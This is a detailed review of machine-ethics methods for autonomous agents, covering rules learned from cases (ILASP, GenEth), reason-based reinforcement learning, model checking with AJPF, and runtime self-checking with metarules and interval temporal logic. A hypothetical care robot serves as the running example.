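Critics can object that programmers who write ethical rules in logic are settling moral disputes by fiat, including ones philosophers have argued about for centuries, such as whether only consequences matter. Dennis and Fisher accept that many dilemmas have no agreed answer, and Berreby and colleagues describe their rules as only one of many possible translations of the philosophers' principles.

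Programmers settle many ethical questions in parts of the program that don't look like ethical rules. Berreby and colleagues' ban on killing excludes all three treatments because their program classes every death from a treatment as a killing. Many doctors would not call a death from a risky treatment a killing. The program also omits the option of giving no treatment, so the ban leaves the doctor with no permitted option. If the program included that option, the ban would permit it, and excluding all three treatments would look more like advice to give none.

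Defenders of logic can reply that the choice is at least visible. Anyone who can read the rules can find the word "killing" and object to it, which is much harder when a neural network has absorbed the same assumption from its training data. An agent also cannot avoid taking sides. When Tom refuses his tablet, his robot will either ask again or leave him alone, whether or not anyone has written a rule about it.

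People can read a rule without seeing what follows from it. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home whose rules were explicit and looked straightforward, but whose designers did not realise that it would leave people in a burning house. Some researchers suggest that stakeholders should approve an agent's values before anyone uses it. Dennis and Fisher conclude from this example that approval is not enough and that designers also have to test the rules on specific cases.

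Another reply is that the reasoning system can stay neutral even if each set of rules does not. Berreby and colleagues' framework can apply either a utilitarian module or a ban on killing to the same facts and compare the verdicts. Dyoub and colleagues describe an earlier project that used a theorem prover to compare ethical codes for two hospital agents. One agent looked after a patient on life support, and the other looked after a patient who needed expensive pain relief. Under the harshest utilitarian code, the agents would end the life support to provide organs for five other people and delay the pain relief to save money. Under the most benevolent code, they would do neither. Hospital managers could use such a comparison to see what a code would lead to before they adopt it.

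This neutrality has limits, though. Berreby and colleagues model theories about duties and consequences, but not virtue ethics, which concerns the character of the person acting. Dyoub and Lisi say their approach works with any underlying ethical theory, since the harms it considers can include violations of privacy or fairness. But someone who believes that a competent adult's refusal is final, however great the risk, would have trouble expressing that belief as one more risk to reduce.

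A neutral framework also does not determine which module the agent should run. Boissier and colleagues note that people rarely rely on a single ethical principle, and they want agents to consider several and judge which leads to the most satisfying decision. The agent then needs preferences among principles, which somebody also has to supply. Baldi and colleagues would leave the final choice to a person, which is reasonable when a patient has refused a tablet and a nurse is nearby. It would not have helped the people in the smart home, who needed the lights on immediately.

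## Can an agent learn its ethical rules from cases?

To write an ethical rule, a designer has to state in general terms when an act is wrong and foresee the situations the rule will cover. Judging one situation at a time is often easier. A nurse may be unable to define when a patient's refusal should be final, but still judge each case confidently. If people agree on enough of these judgments, a program can search for rules that fit them.

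### A search for the shortest rule

Inductive logic programming is a type of machine learning that produces logic programs. The learner receives background knowledge, positive examples that its rules must cover, and negative examples that the rules must exclude. Dyoub and colleagues think the method suits ethics, where examples are scarce, because it needs few of them and because people can read and adjust the rules it produces.

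Suppose Tom sometimes refuses a tablet, and the robot has to decide whether to tell his daughter. A nurse gives her verdict on four refusals:

| Case | Tablet is vital | Tom is confused | Doctor agreed he may skip it | Tell his daughter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

The designer lists the conditions that a rule may use, and the learner tries combinations of them. "Always tell her" covers cases 1 and 2 but also cases 3 and 4. "Tell her if Tom is confused" misses case 2 and wrongly includes case 3. Only one rule with a single condition fits:

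```
tell(C) :- vital(C).
```

In a fifth case, Tom is clear-headed and refuses a vital tablet, but his doctor has agreed that he may skip it. The nurse thinks the robot should not tell his daughter. The rule now gives a wrong verdict, and no other single condition fits all five cases, so the learner has to use two:

```
tell(C) :- vital(C), not doctor_agreed(C).
```

This longer rule also fitted the first four cases, but many learners prefer short rules. Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, use a learner called ILASP, which treats the shortest program that fits as the best. This is a sensible way to avoid fanciful conditions, but a rule's length doesn't show whether it is ethical. After the fourth case and before the fifth, the robot would have reported Tom to his daughter against his doctor's advice because the rule for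 doing so was shorter.

If the designer had left the doctor's agreement off the list, cases 2 and 5 would look identical but have opposite verdicts, so no rule could fit both. But the number of possible rules grows quickly as the list gets longer. With only two propositions, ILASP already has more than a dozen rules to search.

### Learning from ethicists

GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, uses such clashes to identify which features matter. Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue that ethicists agree about many particular cases even when they disagree about theory, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about the right action.

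Each case in GenEth compares two actions. An ethicist decides which features are relevant and scores how far each action satisfies or violates the corresponding duties. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. One of Anderson and Anderson's examples is a car that can take control from its driver. It has duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In the first two cases, only two of these duties make a difference:

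| Case | Better action | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | +2 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | +2 | −2 |

GenEth starts from a principle under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum score difference for each duty until the principle no longer approves the worse action in any case. After case 1, an action is preferable if it is at most one degree worse for the driver's autonomy. Case 2 breaks this principle, because taking control is two degrees worse for autonomy and still right. GenEth therefore adds a clause:

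```
A is preferable to B if
    A is at most 1 degree worse on staying in lane
      and at most 1 degree worse on autonomy
or
    A is at least 1 degree better on staying in lane.
```

If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale.

After six cases, the principle has five clauses. Under one of them, an action that does better on speed is preferable only if it is at most one degree worse at preventing harm. This clause keeps the car from taking control when the driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger.

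Another, cruder clause makes an action preferable if it is at least one degree better on staying in lane, however badly it does on everything else. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. Under this clause, it would be preferable to take control and keep the car in its lane, but under the clause about preventing harm, it would be preferable to leave the driver in control. The principle would then rank each action above the other. It fits all six cases because none of them involves a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything a driving system might do, and expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding a case with a child in the road would presumably correct this clause, but someone would have to think of including it.

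Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 percent) matched the program's, and a majority of the ethicists gave the same answer as the program on every question.

These figures are encouraging but inflated. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. Its principles have to fit all of those cases, so its answers repeated the verdicts it had received. For these questions, the test shows whether other ethicists share the original verdicts. Only the remaining eleven or so questions test whether the principles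 extend to new cases.

### From conversations to facts

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi apply inductive logic programming to customer service chatbots. A company's code of ethics may require honesty and confidentiality, but it rarely explains how these apply to a particular answer. In the method that *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) describes, a trainer types in customers' requests and possible replies, and marks whether each reply is ethical. A learner called ILED then looks for the missing rules. In one example, a chatbot may exaggerate a product's best features but may not mislead customers, for instance by presenting a product as a healthy way to lose weight without significant evidence. A learned rule might look like this:

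```
unethical(Answer) :- claims_healthy(Answer, Product),
                     not evidence_healthy(Product).
```

An agent can learn some of its ethical rules from cases and be given the rest. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes an agent that starts with handwritten rules wherever the company's code of ethics gives a clear procedure, and calls the learner only when no rule fits a case. Dyoub and colleagues want ethicists to approve any rule a program generates.

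The rule above works only if the program's input includes the fact that an answer claims a product is healthy. Detecting that claim is easy when the chatbot uses the word "healthy", and harder when it says that customers feel wonderful after a week. A language model could translate the chatbot's answers into facts the program can use. Borroto and colleagues combine a language model with ILASP in a system called LLM2LAS, which they tested on simple stories with no ethical content.

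In one story, Daniel goes to the kitchen and then to the bedroom. The language model turns each sentence into a logical fact, such as `go_to(daniel, kitchen)`, and helps limit which rules ILASP may consider. A solver then tries to answer "Where is Daniel?" If its answer is wrong, ILASP receives the story with a right answer (the bedroom) and a wrong one (the kitchen), and searches for rules about how going somewhere changes a person's location.

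The stories came from bAbI, a set of 20 reasoning tasks. LLM2LAS solved 15 of them perfectly without human help, taking an average of 40 seconds to learn the rules for each. It solved two more after Borroto and colleagues intervened, for example by adding a rule for counting objects. It failed on the other three because there were too many possible rules to search.

Two of the unsolved tasks involve tracking where objects are, which depends on several facts that the stories don't state, such as that someone who receives a gift then has it. Ethical cases also leave a great deal unstated, so the learner may also struggle with them. Each bAbI task uses only four people, six places and three objects. Customers' complaints are much more varied, and if the language model mistranslates one, the learner will fit its rules to the wrong facts.

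### Correcting an agent with reasons

A learner that receives only verdicts has to guess the reasons for them. People usually give reasons when they criticise someone, and *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes an agent that learns from such criticism. Dargasz (2025) builds and tests such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

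The agent uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It must deliver a package in a small simulated world by crossing a narrow bridge. If it bumps into people on the bridge, it may push them into the river. Other people sometimes fall in by themselves, and they drown unless the agent pulls them out.

At each step, an ethics module works out what the agent ought to do:

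1. It receives the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is in the water.
2. It applies its rules to them. A fully trained agent has two: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off, and if someone is in the water, rescue them.
3. If no action can satisfy both duties, it follows the one with the higher priority. If neither has priority, it picks one at random.
4. If the agent has a duty to rescue someone, a neural network trained for rescues takes over. If it only has to avoid pushing people, it continues its delivery while a filter blocks dangerous moves.

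The agent starts with no ethical rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it neglected and why, for example that it should have carried out a rescue because someone was in the water. The judge supplies the rule, whereas ILASP searches for one. The agent adds the rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had just followed, so a single correction can settle a priority for every later situation with the same facts. This makes learning fast, but it gives a careless correction just as much influence.

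*Acting for the Right Reasons* warns that people may give inconsistent feedback, so it describes a plan to generate the first feedback automatically from handwritten rules. Dargasz did this with a program that had the two rules built in and gave rescues a higher priority. The agent learned exactly these rules and this priority. The test therefore shows that the agent can learn rules from perfectly consistent feedback, but not that it can learn them from people.

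In 1,000 test runs, the agent always delivered its package, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone ended up in the water. It pushed someone off the bridge in each of the 44 runs in which its duties conflicted. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent without explicit rules, using a single reward that combined the delivery, the rescues and a penalty for pushing. The second agent also made every necessary rescue, but it pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the one in the water in time.

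Dargasz defends prioritizing rescues on the grounds that the judge did not know how quickly people drown or how likely a collision was to push someone in. That is reasonable, but the agent could not have used this information, because its rules mention only whether someone is in the water. In a harder version, every run began with a conflict, a person in the water had a 30 percent chance of drowning at each step, and half of all collisions pushed someone in. The agent failed to complete the rescue in more than half of the 1,000 runs and pushed people off the bridge 450 times. Dargasz concedes that such results may make people resent prioritizing rescues.

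Another experiment shows that an agent with a correct rule can still break it. Dargasz trained the agent in a world with two bridges and a person standing permanently on the left one, then moved that person to the right one. The agent pushed people 438 times in 1,000 runs. Its rule against pushing had not changed, so inspecting the rule would not have revealed the fault. The filter that was supposed to enforce the rule had learned that only the left bridge was dangerous, and Dargasz had to retrain both the filter and the delivery network.

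*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to other kinds of agents, including ones that use language models. Its hypothetical example is an AI therapist with a rule to protect patients' private data. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself, and the therapist does nothing, because reporting this would reveal where he is. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, so the therapist adds a rule to report such risks, which outranks the privacy rule. If the patient also asks it not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with a rule about following patients' wishes. Nobody has ranked these two, so the part of the system that pursues its ordinary goals makes the choice. Jahn and colleagues have not yet studied how well the design works with real human advisers.

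### What a learned rule rests on

One advantage learned rules can have over handwritten ones is a record of the cases they came from. GenEth links each clause of its principle to the cases that satisfy it, so an agent could cite a precedent as well as a rule. Someone who objects to the clause about staying in lane can look up the case of the weaving driver and see that the verdict was right but the clause generalises too far from it.

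A missing feature is harder to find, because GenEth detects one only when two cases contradict each other, and that may never happen. Suppose Tom has asked the robot not to discuss his health with his daughter. If the nurse's cases include no such request, the learned rule will fit all of them, but the robot will still discuss his health with her.

The verdicts can also be wrong. GenEth's principle has to fit every case, so the program will add clauses to fit mistaken verdicts too. Collecting more verdicts doesn't necessarily help. Jahn and colleagues cite Delphi, a neural network that learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments and still showed systematic biases.

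Even competent judges may disagree about the cases that matter most. The ethicists in Anderson and Anderson's test disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to give autonomous systems such sensitive decisions, but a robot that brings Tom his tablets will face a similar decision whenever he refuses them.

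Tom could also label the cases himself. Suppose he thinks the robot should tell his daughter only in case 1, when the tablet is vital and he is too confused to decide. From the same five cases, the learner would then produce a different rule, just as short and just as readable as the nurse's:

```
tell(C) :- vital(C), confused(C).
```

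## Can ethical behaviour be proved before the agent is deployed?

Dargasz's delivery agent pushed people off bridges despite a correct rule against it, so reading an agent's rules is not enough to know how it will behave. Engineers can test an agent, but only in situations that someone thinks of trying. Model checking covers every situation the agent could meet in a simplified version of its world.

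### Following every branch

Ordinary model checking starts from an abstract model of a system, which someone has to build and which may differ from the system itself. Agent programs can be checked more directly, because most agent languages run on Java. A tool called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the agent's program on a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point in a run and continue differently. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will later run, and that checking it in advance doesn't slow the agent down.

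The engineer first works out what information the agent could receive from outside, then writes a small program called the verification environment, which supplies this information at random. Whenever AJPF reaches a random choice, it follows one branch until the run ends or reaches a state it has already examined. Then it goes back and follows the other. If any run violates the required property, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample.

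Suppose the designer of Tom's robot adds "Tom is not in the bathroom" to the precondition of the carrying plan, and wants to prove this property:

```
always: not (Belief(in_bathroom(tom)) and Action(enter(bathroom)))
```

In one branch, Tom is in the bedroom when the robot chooses the plan, and he goes into the bathroom while the robot is fetching the tablet. The robot checks the precondition only at the start, so it follows him in. AJPF would return this run step by step. The designer could test the robot every morning for a month and miss this failure because Tom never moved at that moment.

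*Verifying Autonomous Systems* reports a bug of this kind in a program for controlling a satellite. The engineers tried to prove that the satellite would always return to its path after drifting off. The proof failed because, if a request to move elsewhere arrived during the manoeuvre, the satellite could try to go to two places at once.

### Why the properties mention beliefs

The property for Tom's robot concerns what the robot believes about Tom, not where he actually is. AJPF's property language adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions to temporal logic. AJPF can evaluate these operators because a BDI program stores its beliefs and intentions as data.

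Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for stating properties in terms of what the agent believes. First, nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. Second, we judge people similarly, usually accepting that someone acted safely if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. A robot that knowingly does something dangerous is more worrying than one that does so because its sensors were wrong, and properties about beliefs can distinguish the two. The general requirement is that an agent never intends to achieve something it believes will eventually lead to a bad result.

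One example is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. Researchers proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. This holds even if the robot misses a survivor buried under rubble. To prove that it actually finds any survivor who is there, the researchers have to assume that its sensors work, and engineers have to support that assumption in some other way.

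### The least unethical plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this method to the uncrewed aircraft that would land on an empty road rather than in a field with people in it. Normally its agent uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air. It considers ethics only when it has no suitable plan or its plans have failed. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent uses these labels to rank the plans.

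In the scenario they verified, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner offers three more plans, with a higher rank meaning a more serious concern:

| Plan | Concerns it may violate, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn right when meeting head-on (2) |
| Return to base | Do not collide with aircraft (4) |
| Make an emergency landing | Stay above 500 feet (2), do not hit objects on the ground (3), do not collide with aircraft (4) |

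The agent turns left. If that fails too, it returns to base.

AJPF explored every order in which the agent might try these plans and every way they might succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, it proved that if the chosen plan violates that concern, then every plan the agent has not yet tried violates it or another at least as serious. Each proof took less than half a minute and covered 54 states. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the agent acts unethically only when its other options are even less ethical. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), adds the qualification "to the best of its beliefs".

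The four properties are slightly weaker than that conclusion. Suppose that after the left turn failed, the agent made an emergency landing instead of returning to base. It would risk violating three concerns instead of one, but all four properties would still hold, because returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft. The 2013 study mentions that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Still, anyone relying on such a proof should read the formulas as well as their summary.

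The proof also assumes that the planner's labels are correct. The planners in this study were stand-ins with handwritten plans for each scenario. If one of them had omitted the collision risk from the label for returning to base, the agent would have tried returning to base first, and the proof would still have been valid.

### A robot, two humans and a hole

An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions doesn't need such labels. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a "consequence engine" to do this for small wheeled robots. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each available action and scores what would happen to each human and to the robot. Being safe scores 0, a collision 4, and falling into a hole 10.

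In physical trials, robots standing in for humans headed towards a hole. The ethical robot could save a "human" by getting in its way, which triggered the other robot's collision avoidance and made it turn aside. The ethical robot succeeded every time when one "human" was in danger. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

The Python program for these trials mixed the ethical scores with the robot's ordinary steering. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine in a simple language that AJPF could check. Their version filters the actions for one party at a time, starting with the party whose safety comes first:

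```
best(p, A) = the actions in A with the lowest total score for p
allowed    = best(robot, best(humans, A))
```

Suppose a human is about to fall and the robot has three options:

| Action | Score for the human | Score for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to its goal | 10 | 0 |
| Bump into the human and stop | 4 | 4 |
| Bump into the human and roll on into the hole | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

The filter for humans removes the first action, and the filter for the robot then removes the last. If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. Because the order is strict, the robot would drive into the hole even to spare a human a bump. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions for such cases.

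AJPF needs a finite world, so the robot moved on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step, and at each step each human had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and a human who was about to fall in.

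The researchers then had the simulation report when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that human. With these reports, they proved a different property for each human `h`:

```
always: if Belief(danger(h)) and Belief(path_to(h)),
        then never Belief(in_hole(h))
```

The new property is about whether the robot uses the opportunities it believes it has, whereas the original was about what happens to people. The robot therefore no longer violates the property if a human it cannot reach comes to harm. That is a reasonable standard for judging a decision, but it gives people a weaker guarantee. The new property also depends on the robot's *belief* that someone has fallen rather than the fall itself. This makes little difference on a grid where the simulation supplies the robot's perceptions, but a real robot could satisfy the property by failing to notice the fall.

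The property also does not take into account why the robot cannot reach someone. When the researchers transferred their model to PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities, they found that human 1 never fell but human 2 fell about 72 percent of the time. The robot was largely responsible. Before it could tell that anyone was in danger, it always moved first to the same far corner, which left the hole between it and human 2. It never passed up a rescue that it believed was possible, but that first move had made rescuing human 2 impossible. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot predict that a harmless move will leave the robot with only bad options.

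The 72 percent comes from the grid, which is much cruder than the physical robots' world, so it does not predict how those robots would perform. Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine on its own to get a result that did not depend on any particular world. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes (a collision or a fall, for the human or the robot), which makes 2^16, or 65,536, cases. Using AJPF, they proved that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will lead to the human falling into the hole unless it predicts the same for every alternative. This shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly, whether or not its predictions are accurate.

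### An ethical layer for a walking robot

A program rewritten by hand for checking may behave differently from the original. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues reduced this risk in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* with a Python library for BDI rules and a program that automatically translates those rules for AJPF. AJPF still checks the translation rather than the Python code that the robot runs.

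Bremner and colleagues used the library to build an ethical layer, which sits between the part of the robot that proposes tasks and the part that carries them out. The layer simulates each proposed task. If every task would leave a human in danger, a planner suggests new ones, so the robot can step in to help even when its ordinary goals would not lead it to. The layer also logs the robot's beliefs and the rules it applies. As a test code of ethics, they chose Isaac Asimov's laws, under which a robot protects humans first, obeys them second and protects itself third. They chose these laws for being simple and well known, and accept that the laws have obvious shortcomings.

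In the demonstrations, one humanoid robot played a human and walked towards a dangerous object. The ethical robot went to intercept the "human", even when this meant approaching danger and postponing an order. It predicted walking times inaccurately, so it arrived from the side instead of in front. But it replanned about once a second and still stopped the "human" in time.

AJPF then checked a property for each law. The first was that if the robot selects a task that puts the human in significant danger, the alternative would put the human in greater danger. The time this took depended heavily on how many tasks the robot had to choose from:

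| Tasks | Assumptions about comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

This is an example of *state explosion*. Each new task has to be compared with all the others on several measures, and the numbers of possible results multiply.

The assumption in the last row also excluded circular safety rankings. Without it, the verification environment could report that task A was safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. No task was then best, so the agent selected none, and AJPF reported a failure that real distances could not cause. Bremner and colleagues argued informally that the excluded cases do not occur. They also suggest monitoring such assumptions while the robot runs.

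The proof covers three tasks, but the robot compared five in its rescue demonstrations: walking to either of two objects or to one of three interception points. Bremner and colleagues regard three as sufficient because the planner adds three tasks. Since the rule compares tasks in pairs, perhaps nothing new can go wrong with five, but AJPF has not checked this.

The proof also takes the comparisons between tasks as given. In most demonstrations, the robot counted two tasks as equally safe for the human if both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from danger. The proof would have been the same if someone had typed 1.5 centimetres by mistake.

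### Newer proofs, and checks on the rules

Engineers still use AJPF. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave a robot that inspects nuclear sites a separate BDI agent with a single plan. In the notation used for Tom's robot, it would be roughly:

```
Belief(too_close) <- Action(stop_moving), +Belief(stopped).
```

The robot was required to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within five centimetres. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so the proof instead showed that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it *eventually* believes it has stopped. But the plan itself adds this belief right after the stop command, so the property would hold even if the robot kept moving.

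To supplement this proof, Benjumea and colleagues used a second tool to prove that a model of the component that passes on speed commands sends a speed of zero once the agent has requested a stop. They also moved obstacles into the robot's path in a laboratory, and it stopped every time. They caution that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, since it may have stopped next to a hazard.

All these proofs take the agent's rules as given, but the rules may be faulty too. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, check the rules before checking the agent. Two of their rules for a home-care robot are, in plain English:

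- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes. If the user does not agree to this, do not call during those four minutes.

One tool detected that these rules can conflict. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call for help by the third minute but is not allowed to call until the fourth. Another tool showed that the robot would never call for help when a person is unconscious, because that person cannot agree to the call.

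Calinescu and colleagues repair the second rule by applying the ban only to users who respond, and only for one minute. This solves both problems, but after one minute the rule no longer protects a user's refusal, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have been narrower. Removing a contradiction can change the ethics of a rule, so their wish to involve stakeholders in such repairs is sensible.

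They then check a model of the robot against the rules, using a method that can handle deadlines. In one design, the robot was slow to stop fetching ingredients when the user fell, and the tool produced a run in which it called for help after five minutes instead of four. Existing software can generate the robot's code from a model that passes the check.

*Formal Raising* (2026) describes other recent work in this area. For example, Priya and Rao combine temporal logic with operators for obligation and permission to verify properties such as fairness.

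### Evidence that testing cannot supply

Most of these proofs don't cover whether anyone gets hurt, which is arguably what people care about most. Human 2 fell into the hole in most runs, even though the engine had applied its priorities correctly. The proofs also don't establish that the priorities are right. Dennis and Fisher note that engineers can't simply check that an agent gives the correct answer to a dilemma when people disagree on what that answer is.

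Fisher, Dennis and Webster reply that such proofs are still useful evidence when a regulator decides whether to certify a machine. The safety case for a crewed aircraft normally relies on the assumption that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, which is rarely examined further. For an uncrewed aircraft, engineers can check every choice the agent could make, so the proof replaces an assumption that regulators have to accept when a person is flying.

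Testing cannot provide the same evidence as a proof. Bremner and colleagues describe five demonstrations, each representative of several trials. Running more could never rule out that some untried combination of inputs would make the robot choose wrongly. But only the demonstrations could show that the robot walks fast enough to reach someone in time.

Engineers can also use a proof to decide where to concentrate their tests. Suppose the designer of Tom's robot corrects the carrying plan, and AJPF proves that the robot never enters the bathroom while it believes Tom is there. If the robot still walks in on him, either it had a false belief or it didn't carry out its decision correctly. The designer can then test how often the door sensor misses someone by repeatedly going in and out of the bathroom.

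## Can an agent check its own behaviour while it runs?

A proof that Tom's robot never enters the bathroom while it believes he is there applies only to the program the designer checked. If the robot later learns a new way to deliver tablets, or Tom's daughter buys a second robot that sends it requests, the proof may no longer cover what it does. Costantini argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, or for open systems that other agents can join and leave. Designers can't list in advance everything such an agent will come across. Costantini (2021), in *Self-checking Logical Agents*, adds that even a known set of events can produce too many combinations to examine. For example, ten different events can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders.

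Runtime verification avoids this problem by checking only the run that happens. *RV4JaCa* (2022) describes how engineers generate a monitor from a formal property, which then reports whether the system's events satisfy that property. This takes much less computing than exploring every possible run, but it gives no information about runs that haven't happened yet. Costantini wants agents to check themselves in this way and correct the faults they find.

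### Permission before each action

One of Costantini's two devices controls single actions. The programmer writes *metarules*, which are rules about the agent's own actions and goals. A `solve` rule gives the conditions for allowing an action, and a `solve_not` rule gives the conditions for blocking it.

The conditions can depend on the context and on the agent's role. Costantini's example is an encounter with a possible criminal. In a video game, a player may shoot the enemy, unless small children are watching. In real life, a citizen may shout or call the police, while a police officer may also make an arrest. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rule are:

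```
solve(do(Act))     :- context(C), role(R), allowed(C, R, Act), ethical(C, R, Act).
solve_not(do(Act)) :- context(C), ethical_exception(C, Act).
```

Suppose Tom's robot is about to tell him aloud which tablets he is taking, and a neighbour is in the room:

1. The robot's ordinary program reaches the action. The interpreter, which runs the program, pauses and looks for metarules that apply.
2. It tries to prove `solve`. The robot's role is carer, and the designer has listed talking about medicine as allowed and ethical for carers in any context, so the proof succeeds.
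3. It tries to prove `solve_not`. The context is that a visitor is present, and the designer has listed talking about medicine as an exception in that context, so this proof succeeds too.
4. The interpreter cancels the action. If the neighbour had not been there, `solve_not` would have failed and the robot would have spoken.

The two rules have opposite effects when the designer forgets something. If the designer forgets to list an action as allowed, the interpreter can't prove `solve`, so the robot does nothing. If the designer forgets an exception, the interpreter can't prove `solve_not`, so the robot discusses Tom's medicine in front of the neighbour. If no metarule covers an action, the robot performs it unchecked.

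Costantini leaves the definition of `ethical` to the designer, who can write it by hand or have the agent learn it from cases. The metarules only enforce that definition.

### Conditions over time

Many requirements concern a period of time, not a single action. For these, Costantini uses a temporal logic called A-ILTL (Agent-Oriented Interval Linear Temporal Logic), in which "always", "eventually" and "never" can each apply to an interval. A constraint combines one of these operators with a condition, a frequency for checking it, and a repair. In an office, for example:

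```
ALWAYS (8:00 to 17:00; every 10 minutes)   19 <= temperature <= 21
    ÷  change_temperature(cheapest_energy_source)
```

Every ten minutes during office hours, the agent checks whether the temperature is between 19 and 21 degrees. If it isn't, the agent carries out the repair written after the `÷` sign, using whichever energy source is cheapest at that moment.

Without intervals, a monitor can't always determine whether a property holds. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines three verdicts. The monitor returns "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the property, "violated" if every continuation would violate it, and "unknown" otherwise.

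Suppose that whenever a tablet is due, the robot must eventually remind Tom. A monitor's verdict on this requirement stays "unknown" for as long as the robot runs, because a late reminder could still come and the robot could still miss a future one. If the robot has to remind Tom between 8:00 and 8:10, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the ten minutes are over if he gets no reminder in that time.

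Costantini's more elaborate constraints also depend on events. One requires a robot's battery to stay above a low level for six hours after a recharge, as long as the robot does only normal work. If the charge runs low during normal work, the robot has *violated* the constraint, and it alerts the user to a possible fault in the battery or the charging station. But if a pipe bursts and the robot spends an hour drying the floor, this unusual work *breaks* the constraint. The constraint then no longer applies, and the robot just goes to recharge. This is much like the difference between breaching a duty and having an exception to it.

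### A breach between two checks

Costantini applies the method to limited resources such as water, because wasting them is a common kind of unethical behaviour. The constraint requires that after a supply arrives, the amount left never falls below a threshold, whatever the agent then consumes. If it does, the repair blocks further consumption. A softer version lets the agent consume only small amounts once the level nears the threshold.

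Suppose Tom's robot washes the floors with water from a tank that should never hold less than 20 litres, and it checks the tank every ten minutes:

| Time | Event | Litres left | Result of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Check | 30 | No violation |
| 9:01–9:08 | The robot washes the floor, using 2 litres a minute | 16 at the end | |
| 9:09 | A delivery adds 30 litres | 46 | |
| 9:10 | Check | 46 | No violation |

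The level was below 20 litres for about three minutes, but neither check found a problem. Costantini acknowledges that this can happen and suggests either checking more often or setting the threshold higher as a precaution. How much higher depends on how fast the water can run out:

```
alarm level = threshold + (fastest use × time between checks)
            = 20 + (2 × 10) = 40 litres
```

With an alarm level of 40, the robot would have stopped using water at 9:00. If it checked every minute, an alarm level of 22 would be enough, so frequent checks let it use more of the tank.

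The frequency also changes what the constraint means. In Costantini's definition, an operator with a frequency applies only to the states in which a check takes place, so the robot satisfied its constraint that morning. Someone who read its log later might wrongly conclude that the tank had never held less than 20 litres.

A metarule would prevent this breach, because the interpreter applies it before every action:

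```
solve_not(use_water(Q)) :- water_left(V), V - Q < 20.
```

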